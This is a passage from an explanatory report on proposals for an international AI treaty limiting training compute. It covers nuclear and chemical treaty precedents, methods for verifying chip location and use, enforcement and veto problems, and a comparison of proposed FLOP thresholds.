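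The IAEA's founding Statute, in force since 1957, allows the Agency to inspect nuclear sites, but generally only where a state has agreed to it. Most states that have agreed did so through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the Agency. The state then declares all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and reports any changes. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the state's accounts. They aim to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, which might be enough for a state to make a bomb.

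This worked much better for declared sites than for secret ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a hidden weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The Agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states may choose to accept. States that accept it must declare more, including some research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. They must also let inspectors visit at 24 hours' notice or less and take swabs for traces of undeclared material. More than 140 states have brought it into force.

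If the inspectors suspect a breach, the case goes to the Agency's Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. It decides by vote, and no member has a veto. The Board can tell the state to correct the breach, and the Statute requires it to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which alone can order sanctions or authorise force. The Agency itself can impose only mild penalties. It can stop technical assistance, ask for the return of material it supplied, and suspend the privileges of membership.

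The NPT exempts the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France from compulsory inspection, although each lets the Agency into some civil sites. An AI treaty that limits compute could not copy this exemption, because two of those five are the leading AI powers, where inspection would matter most. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a later proposal to prevent superintelligence, recognises in its preamble that its stability depends on verifying every party's compliance. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a closer precedent on this point, because the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other.

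### Where the Agency's power ended in North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, and its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The Agency's laboratory analysis showed that North Korea had done so several times. In February 1993 the Agency asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

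On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. By then the Agency had done everything it could. Its scientists had detected a false declaration from a few samples, but nobody could make the government open the two sites.

The Council called on North Korea to reconsider and imposed no sanctions. China abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and left the NPT in January 2003. The Board referred the case again the next month, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

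Thirteen years passed between the first referral and those sanctions. In 1993 the inspectors gave governments plenty of warning, and they used some of that time to negotiate a freeze that lasted eight years. A similar delay would do far more damage with AI, because a training run takes months and the finished model is easy to copy.

### Do the weapons treaties support Odlum's claim?

Geoffrey Odlum, a retired diplomat who signed the letter, claimed in the release that the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties had proved effective at setting "enforceable and verifiable global rules". But these treaties differ too much for one description to fit all three.

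| Treaty | Who checks | What has followed a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The IAEA, in states without nuclear weapons | Council sanctions on Iran from 2006; years of delay over North Korea |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Its own inspectorate, the OPCW | Syria lost its voting rights in 2021, four years after a sarin attack |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme and faced no formal penalty |

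The chemical convention supports Odlum best. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants as well as military sites, and by July 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, though none has done so. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites this power as a precedent for inspecting AI developers and data centres.

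Odlum's third example, the Biological Weapons Convention, counts against the claim. It has been in force since 1975 without a verification body. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that held the treaty's official documents, violated it on an enormous scale, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors could catch cheats and feared that they would expose commercial and defence secrets. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

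Odlum could fairly say that the treaties have made these weapons rarer. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. This is evidence that rules can work when most states want to keep them, but much weaker evidence that anyone can enforce them against a determined or powerful state. The biological case should also worry supporters of an AI treaty, because civil and military AI work look alike and the secrets are valuable, which are the same features that made biological inspections so unattractive.

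### What would an AI commission have to observe?

To check a compute threshold, inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are used for. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say that a treaty body must track new chips, find existing chips that their owners have hidden, and make sure that monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden.

New chips are the easiest to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory these processors need. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and follow it to a registered data centre.

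Existing chips are harder to account for. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They have identified the buildings that house only about 15 per cent, although they looked just for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. With a gap that size, an inspector could not rule out a large hidden cluster by adding up the known ones, though the gap does not mean that anyone has hidden the chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that the value of checks on how people use chips is limited by the share of the total stock they cover.

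Satellites can help check the largest sites. The table gives sizes in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The last two columns again use MIRI's optimistic estimate of the H100's speed, so real training runs would probably take about three times as long.

| Size of site | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP |
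|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for the building's size | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 1,000 chips | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100 chips | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 3 years |

A program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. None of these sites had been hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

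A commission's workload would also depend on how many sites it had to watch. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, roughly comparable with the 1,300 or so nuclear facilities and other locations that the IAEA covers. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres were above 0.1 megawatts, so a commission that needed to watch those would have around ten or twenty times as many sites as the IAEA.

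This creates a problem for the letter's proposal to lower the thresholds over time. If a 10^25 threshold fell threefold a year for three years, a 100-chip site could exceed it in about six weeks at the speed in the table. Each reduction would allow smaller sites to exceed the threshold, and inspectors are least able to find small sites. If countries tracked all new chips from the start, they would have to search only for old ones, and that search would get easier as the old chips wore out. Each year without tracking adds to the number of chips inspectors would have to find later.

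### Which methods work now?

Even if inspectors know about a data centre, they still have to tell whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-related methods for monitoring, verification and enforcement and rated how ready each was. The table groups the main ones by purpose.

| Purpose | Usable now | Needs some engineering | Needs years of research |
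|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Trade records; site inspections | A chip registry; software that checks location | Tamper-resistant location hardware |
| Checking what they do | Cloud billing records; rough power readings; software that recognises training if the operator cooperates | Software that recognises training despite attempts to deceive it | Counters inside chips; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model |
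| Stopping forbidden use | Refusal of service by cloud companies; export controls | External limits on the size of clusters | Off-switches inside chips |

The location software works with a trusted server, which sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

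The methods that a treaty between rivals needs most are the least developed. A tamper-resistant counter inside each chip would measure training compute directly, but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years for enough chips to have them. If companies had started on the day the letter appeared, the counters would come into wide use between 2029 and 2031.

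Ansari argues that these devices do not have to be unbreakable. A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be slow and expensive. If tampering left marks, inspectors examining a random sample would have a fair chance of catching it. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle.

The newest evidence is about detecting training from a data centre's electricity use. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between heavy calculation and exchanging results, often about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls in step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this pattern. In their simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm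 rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of those runs. In small experiments, an operator using this disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much compute to get the same result.

These figures are encouraging for a cheap device, but they come from simulated power data, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) then measured a real chip by clamping a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recording 23.4 hours of activity. The monitoring software learned what permitted work looked like and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which the operator alternated hidden training with declared work, typically within three seconds, and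 raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

At that rate, 100,000 chips with one monitor each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals. A more serious weakness is that the software has to learn from an honest recording. Kimpson found that an operator who interferes with that recording can blind the monitor without causing any alarms. The experiment also used a small model and did not test an operator who adapted to the detector. Still, Ansari had complained in April that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for this kind of detection, and by November there were two sets of figures.

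Other researchers want to avoid trusting the chips at all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would still have to check whether the recorded work was allowed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests doing such checks in a data centre that both sides have verified, where software could examine secret information without showing it to either government.

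The most relevant assessment for a treaty that included both leading AI powers is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in late November by Chinese and Western researchers. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches to verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They say that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing. Three years after the letter, specialists who favour cooperation were still not offering governments a finished system, though they seem to agree that part of one is possible. The United Nations' advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify already or soon.

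### Disclosing what companies do with their compute

Eli Lifland, one of the letter's five organisers, returned to the problem in November 2026 with a narrower proposal, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. AI companies would regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research and development, safety research, and serving customers. Outside auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support.

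The letter's thresholds apply to the training of one model at a time. The disclosures Lifland proposes would cover everything a company does with its chips, including the thousands of experiments that lead to better algorithms and so make a fixed threshold less effective. Lifland argues that if governments delay only the large training runs, software improvements will accumulate unused and could cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumes. With reliable disclosures, governments could instead limit the share of compute used for AI research, for example to 10 per cent.

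Auditors would have to confirm that the company uses its declared chips as it reports and that it has no others. The second check matters because a small number of hidden chips could allow a large breach. If a company declared 100,000 chips and the rules let it use 10 per cent of them for research, it could use 10,000. If it used all of those and another 5,000 secret chips for research, the auditors' count would be wrong by only 5 per cent, but the company would be doing 50 per cent more research than the rules allowed.

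Lifland presents this as a first step and claims only medium confidence in the arguments. One objection, from *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, is that figures for broad categories, such as the split between training and other uses, would not be enough to stop covert development, and that verifiers need evidence about individual tasks. This is probably right for two hostile governments, but auditors can visit companies under the same national law and courts can fine them, so for companies rough totals would be a considerable improvement on what exists now.

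Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are optimistic that independent auditors can check compliance with limits on frontier development. But *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, notes that today's outside evaluators often have few resources and see little of how companies develop their models.

### How much may the inspectors see?

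Governments will have to decide how much inspection is enough, because technology will not settle the question. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls the talks on banning nuclear tests in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections gave reassurance, but they also created opportunities to spy. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, rather than a scientific calculation. Later that year the two countries signed a treaty that did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

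The same problem is worse for AI. Records detailed enough to show that a company did not break a training limit may also reveal how it trains its models, and a rival could use that knowledge at once. If the parties hide more detail to protect secrets, they can be less sure that others are complying. Daley also warns that better analytical tools would let inspectors infer more secrets from the same records, so improvements in verification could make a government less willing to allow it.

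This is partly why the choice of inspectors matters. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* makes the case for Australia, which has no frontier laboratories to protect and no advanced programme that could use stolen methods. Australia already hosts 21 stations of the network that detects nuclear tests. China might object to an American ally, as the article acknowledges, and a real commission would need staff from several countries. Countries without leading laboratories also tend to have fewer people who know how those laboratories work, so their inspectors might be more neutral but easier to fool.

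### What could follow a breach?

Good inspection does not by itself ensure compliance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes this point about its own proposals, which include video inspections of data centres and surprise requests to return particular chips. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise cover how to discover a violation but leave the response to others. Bilge's group also left the response open in the letter, so governments have several options.

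Cutting off a country's chip supply is the most direct penalty. Few companies make the chips, so a few governments could do this quickly. But it would not disable chips the country already has, and it would hardly threaten the United States, whose companies design most of them. The threat is also weaker against China than it seems, because the United States already withholds advanced chips from it. Relaxing those export controls in return for China accepting inspection might work better.

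Cloud companies could also refuse to serve an offender. Scholefield and colleagues describe one scheme in which developers would need a licence for large training runs and cloud companies would turn away anyone without one. This approach suits breaches by private companies but would have little effect on a government with its own data centres.

The commission could withdraw the safe APIs, a penalty it could impose quickly and reverse easily. But this would hurt hospitals and businesses that had nothing to do with the breach. It would also give the offending country a stronger reason to build its own model, which the APIs were supposed to prevent. A state that had broken the treaty by training a powerful model might no longer need the APIs.

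Wider trade measures would reach more countries. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a proposal to certify states that meet international standards and require them to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. They cite research which found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. Restricting trade with a small country would cost little, but few governments would willingly restrict trade with their largest trading partner over a disputed training run.

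Remote off-switches in chips would be the strongest tool but possibly the least acceptable, because whoever held the keys would have power over other countries' hospitals, banks and armies. They would also take years to develop. Ansari describes proposals to require the consent of several governments before anyone used the switches, but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

### The veto

An AI commission modelled on the IAEA would send serious cases to the Security Council. A decision there needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Those members, which are also the five countries the NPT exempts from compulsory inspection, include the United States and China. Either could block any sanctions against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or the use of force.

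Permanent members also use their vetoes to protect allies. In 2017 investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. In 2024 another Russian veto ended the work of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. A referral would therefore be most useful against a country that neither has a veto nor is protected by one, and such a country is unlikely to be a leader in AI.

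Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A single permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, though Russia and China disputed its validity. An AI treaty could include similar automatic penalties, or let a majority of its parties decide on penalties without the Council. The United States and China would have to accept such an arrangement in advance, knowing that others might use it against them.

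For those two countries, the most credible consequence of a breach is that the other would stop complying too. International law allows parties to suspend a treaty after a serious breach. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by their 1987 treaty, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The withdrawal freed the United States from the treaty's limits but did not bring Russia back into compliance.

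This kind of deterrence depends on detecting a breach early. If China learned of a secret American training run in its first week, it could start one of its own and the United States would have gained little by cheating, but a year later China might be too far behind to respond. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require trust. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the two governments discussed a more modest system in September 2026, for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents. Such notices would help with accidents, but neither side could rely on the other to report its own violations.

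Daley suggests that, before signing, the parties should agree on what counts as a significant breach and what will follow one. Otherwise each case becomes a negotiation in which powerful countries have the advantage. Minor breaches, such as a late report or an arithmetical mistake about a training run, would presumably need a mild response, because a commission that treated them as seriously as a secret data centre would soon lose its members' cooperation.

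### Countries that stay out or leave

The letter calls for "internationally upheld" thresholds but does not explain how parties should treat a country that never joins. Without some restriction, a company could move its training there. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem by forbidding its members to trade the most dangerous chemicals with non-members, which gives chemical industries a reason to want their governments to join. An AI treaty could likewise forbid its members to sell advanced chips to non-members or let them use large data centres remotely. Of the eight later proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's included limits on cloud access for non-parties.

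These measures would put pressure on countries that import their chips and computing. They would be much less effective if the United States or China stayed out of the treaty, and other countries might reasonably refuse to be bound until both had ratified it.

Withdrawal is a different problem because a country could prepare for it while still a member. It might lawfully buy chips and build data centres under inspection, then leave and use them for anything it liked. The NPT requires three months' notice, and a site with 10,000 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP several times over in that period. A longer notice period would give other countries more time to react. The treaty could also require that chips bought under it stay under inspection after the buyer leaves, much as the IAEA can ask for the return of nuclear material it has supplied. But a government that had decided to leave might refuse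 to let inspectors in, and other countries would have to choose from the same list of penalties.

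## How specific were the proposals, and what did the draft treaty add?

Bilge's group left governments to write nearly all of the treaty's wording, which would settle questions about membership, withdrawal and penalties. But Bilge had also led the writing of a separate draft treaty, whose limits would have barred any company from using as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The letter's signatories had not endorsed those limits, and some would probably have objected.

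### What a treaty text has to settle

The draft treaty is called the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC). The PRWeb release called it "a first attempt at producing a concrete blueprint". Scholefield and colleagues summarised its thresholds, laboratory and commission in their review of treaty proposals. They thank Bilge for his insights, so a serious error about his draft is less likely.

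The table compares the draft treaty with *Urging an International AI Treaty*. "Unknown" marks points that the review does not cover, though the draft may well have settled some of them.

| Question | The letter | The draft treaty | Known to be settled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Governments worldwide | More than two states; which ones is unknown | Neither |
| Definitions | None | Unknown | Neither |
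| Threshold values | None | 10^23 FLOP for everyone except a joint laboratory; 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the laboratory too | The draft treaty |
| Who may revise the thresholds | A procedure to lower them, with nobody named to run it | Unknown | Neither |
| Laboratory's mandate | Safety research and a platform for safe AI development | Safety research and all development above 10^23 FLOP | The draft treaty |
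| Laboratory's funding | Pooled resources, with no amounts | Unknown | Neither |
| Commission's powers | Monitoring | A named commission; its powers are unknown | The letter, in part |
| Military uses | Not mentioned | Unknown | Neither |
| Entry into force | Ratification, with no number of states | Unknown | Neither |
| Disputes | Not mentioned | Unknown | Neither |

Any short petition has gaps like these, and some would be easy to fill. Governments could probably agree on how many ratifications to require. Military uses are harder, because they could determine whether the leading powers join. The signatories wanted thresholds for "any given AI model", which, read literally, includes models trained by an army. A government might let inspectors into its companies but not its military data centres, and a treaty with that exception would not slow the arms race.

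### How other drafts filled the gaps

That autumn, Miotti and Wasil published a draft treaty a few pages long. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* has 14 articles and borrows principles from the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Bilge's draft treaty. It would ban civilian and military systems above 10^24 FLOP. It would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, and a party could leave with six months' notice.

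Some of these answers are weaker than they look. Malta and Iceland could bring the treaty into force by themselves, and it would bind only them. Parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so a government that rejected every option would face no deadline and no court. On inspections, parties would promise to report large concentrations of chips and to negotiate in good faith about creating an international agency. A country that ratified the treaty would therefore accept a ban before anyone had agreed on who would verify compliance.

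The definitions also cause problems. Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, meaning numbers stored as 32 binary digits. Developers do most of the arithmetic in large training runs with 16 bits or fewer because it is faster, so a company could argue that most of its training did not count. The draft also bans "human-level" AI regardless of compute, which it defines as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks, but it includes no test for whether a model has reached that level.

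Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) defines training compute more carefully. When a smaller model is trained on a larger model's outputs, the definition counts the compute used to train both, which closes the distillation loophole.

A treaty also has to specify who may change its thresholds. Miotti and Wasil wanted the parties to review theirs in Geneva at least once a year, but gave the power to adjust them to the proposed agency. An annual conference could not keep up if thresholds needed revision every couple of months, as Heim and Koessler thought they might, according to Scholefield and colleagues.

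MIRI's 2025 model agreement has a faster procedure. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a technical body would update the thresholds, and its director-general could change them in an emergency for up to 30 days. After that, the change would need approval from an executive council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China and decide unanimously. The council could also veto the technical body's decisions. Officials could therefore respond to a new training method within days, but either government could prevent a lower threshold from becoming permanent.

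Under MIRI's agreement, a state would also have five days to respond to an inquiry about a possible violation. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice.

### What the draft treaty's numbers meant

Scholefield and colleagues report that the draft treaty would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP and would prohibit anyone from developing models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory would also work on the "alignment problem", or how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. The treaty would create an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission as well.

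The lower limit was about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3, which was three years old when the letter appeared. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, near 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about four-fifths of the upper limit. OpenAI has not published the actual figure. If it is more than 25 per cent above that estimate, GPT-4 exceeded the upper limit and would have fallen under the outright ban.

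Bilge apparently set the upper limit just above the largest model then in use. If so, the draft treaty would have stopped training runs from growing much beyond GPT-4's and moved all the large ones from companies to an international laboratory. At MIRI's estimate of about $1 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, a run at the companies' limit would have cost roughly $100,000, and one at the laboratory's limit roughly $25 million. A company competing with ChatGPT in 2023 would have had to spend far more than $100,000 on training. Companies could have gone on building products and small specialised models, but not a sizeable new general-purpose model.

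Even so, the lower limit would have weakened quickly if nobody reduced it. At the older estimate of a threefold annual gain in efficiency, a developer with 10^23 FLOP in October 2026 could match a model that needed 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in October 2023. At Ho's tenfold estimate, the developer could match one that needed 10^26 FLOP, five times the estimate for GPT-4. The letter includes a procedure for lowering the limit, but it is unknown whether the draft treaty does.

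GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), using data from Epoch AI, reported about 30 such models available to the public by April 2025, and two above 10^26 FLOP. Between two and about 30 models were therefore above the draft treaty's threshold for an outright ban, 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. These included Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

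Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross 10^25 FLOP within months, so the number above that level in December 2026 is probably well over 30. There is no reliable count of models above 10^23 FLOP, but the number must be much higher, because it includes all of those models and many smaller ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306, and a median of 81 above 10^26 FLOP.

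Governments that adopted the draft treaty's limits now would have to decide what to do with these models. Miotti and Wasil's treaty text bans even possessing or using systems above its limit, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4. MIRI would let people keep using existing models but forbid anyone to train one further with more than 10^23 FLOP. This is more practical, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Bilge's position on existing models is unknown.

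### Why the limits differ so widely

Other proposals set very different compute thresholds. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Trager and others suggested a threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 2023 and would require companies to obtain a licence for runs above it. PauseAI, a campaign group, chose 10^25 FLOP and also considers the number of parameters and whether developers expect a model's abilities to exceed GPT-4's, though it acknowledges that abilities are hard to predict. Aguirre gives an example in which developers register runs above 10^25 FLOP and may not exceed 10^27.

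| Proposal | Duties begin | Ban on companies | Ban on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Bilge) | None reported | 10^23 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Trager and others | 10^24 FLOP | None reported | None reported |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP | None reported | None reported |
| MIRI | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, with authorised exceptions |
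| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |

The proposed limits on companies range from 10^23 FLOP, in the draft treaty, to 10^27, a factor of 10,000. The lowest and highest numbers in the table differ by a factor of a million, but this exaggerates the disagreement, because the lowest is a threshold for regulation and the highest is a cap on training. The draft treaty also has no reported middle tier in which a company could train a larger model under supervision, whereas Miotti and Wasil's proposal has one covering three orders of magnitude.

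Much of the remaining difference comes from how people chose the numbers. Nobody knew how much compute a dangerous model would need, so people tended to start from a model they already knew. Miotti and Wasil described 10^24 FLOP as "around the size of ChatGPT". PauseAI's criteria refer to GPT-4, and Bilge's two limits are close to GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI used nearly 70 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, so two people who disagree about whether to stop one generation earlier will propose limits that far apart.

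Miotti and Wasil also gave more general reasons for the 10^24 FLOP limit, but these are not very convincing. They cited a 1998 forecast by Hans Moravec of when computers would match the human brain, GPT-4's high marks in professional exams, and experts who expected human-level AI within a few years. These are reasons to worry, but they would support a limit of 10^23 or 10^25 just as well. Moravec's forecast was about processing power, which is measured in operations per second, while a training limit counts the total operations in a run. Miotti and Wasil also wrote twice that a threshold set "too low" could let companies build human-level AI, when they clearly meant too high. Their best argument for the number is that the vast majority of AI development uses far less compute, so a ban would affect few people.

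Two years later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets its ban at the same level and explains more clearly why that level is so low. MIRI's researchers want a margin for error, and they expect better algorithms to make a model trained at the limit considerably more capable by the time the agreement takes effect. They point out that several good models of 2025 were trained only slightly above 10^24 FLOP, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10^24.

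Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe much lower than MIRI does, or expects a warning before it, could accept the same facts and choose 10^26. Better measurements of compute would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about how much risk to accept.

How strict a compute limit is also depends on when it was proposed. According to Ansari, the compute used to train leading models doubled about every six months, so a limit proposed in October 2023 would have needed to be about 16 times higher two years later to be equally permissive. A newer proposal with a higher limit is therefore not necessarily more lenient. MIRI kept to 10^24 FLOP while the leading companies moved far beyond it, so its ban was much stricter than the same limit had been in 2023.

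The limit also depends on what else is in the treaty. Bilge could set a low limit for companies because the joint laboratory would still develop larger models. MIRI would restrict research into better algorithms, so its limit would not have to fall as fast. Aguirre could allow larger models because his proposal would also limit how fast anyone could run a model, to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips by MIRI's estimate.

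Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found numerical thresholds in only four, with bans set at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The other four dealt mainly with verification. One of the bans at 10^27 comes from another proposal by Miotti, who has therefore supported limits that differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Was the vagueness useful?

The draft treaty already existed when Bilge's group published the letter, so the organisers could have asked the signatories to support specific limits, but they chose not to. The letter's vagueness may have made a broad coalition possible, or it may have hidden a disagreement about whether the treaty should stop large training runs or only supervise them.

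The first interpretation is plausible because of who signed. Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board and Victoria Krakovna worked at Google DeepMind. Under a limit of 10^23 FLOP, neither company could have trained a competitive language model, so a letter with that limit would probably have lost both signatures. It might also have lost Bengio's, since he had asked only that companies show their largest systems to be safe.

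Diplomats also often begin without numbers. Scholefield and colleagues discuss framework conventions, in which states first accept broad obligations and then specify them in later agreements called protocols. The 1992 UN climate convention committed its parties to stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere without setting a level. The NPT does not define how much plutonium is cause for concern, and inspectors use a figure from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose doesn't set a threshold either, but it would have national AI safety institutes choose and revise one. This is still more specific than the letter, because governments would know who was responsible for the number.

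Even a first agreement needs some detail. Scholefield and colleagues cite advice from Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos that a framework convention on AI should list its likely protocols, set a timetable for negotiating them, and specify how verification would work. The letter's four components could serve as a rough list of protocols, but the letter has no timetable and leaves verification to a commission with undefined powers.

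Good evidence also supports the second interpretation. The organisers' summary in the press release and Bilge's draft treaty both described a ban, while Bengio's statement described something closer to a safety review. A government that wanted to follow the letter could not have told from it whether to prohibit a successor to GPT-4 or review it.

These rules would also need different institutions. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) sketches a system of supervision. National regulators would assess risks and approve projects in advance, and an international agency would monitor the regulators and align their rules. A separate agreement would restrict the spread of advanced chips. This system would need many more safety reviewers than a ban.

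Later appeals offer some evidence about whether the organisers needed to be so vague. In 2025 about 200 experts and public figures, including former presidents and ministers from several countries, called for international "red lines" for AI. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* noted that they did not demand concrete next steps, though they suggested a path from draft rules to a binding treaty. This fits the view that eminent people will sign more readily if the details are open. But the signatories did specify that they wanted a prohibition on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI.

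An even blunter appeal later drew more support. MIRI's researchers recount that in late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. AI had advanced a great deal since 2023, so the same wording might have attracted far fewer people then. The statement has no compute threshold, but it is clear about the ban and the conditions for lifting it.

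Bilge's group could have done this too. Leaving out the numbers was sensible, because the signatories would have had little basis for choosing between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and negotiators would have changed the figure anyway. Leaving out the kind of rule is harder to defend, because one more sentence would have specified whether a developer that reached the threshold had to stop or pass a safety review. Some signatories might have dropped out, but governments would have known what the others supported.

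## Did governments act on the letter, and why was no treaty negotiated?

No government took up the letter's central request. The Bletchley summit produced a declaration, a plan for testing models and a promise of a scientific report, but no working group to draft a treaty. Over the next three years, governments created laws and institutions that resemble some of the letter's proposals. No government appears to have credited Bilge's group for them, and no international agreement limits the compute that developers may use to train a model.

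### What governments agreed at Bletchley

On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and expressed concern about misuse and loss of control, two of the letter's three categories of risk. This overlap doesn't show that the letter influenced them, because the British government had already chosen those two risks as the summit's focus in September.

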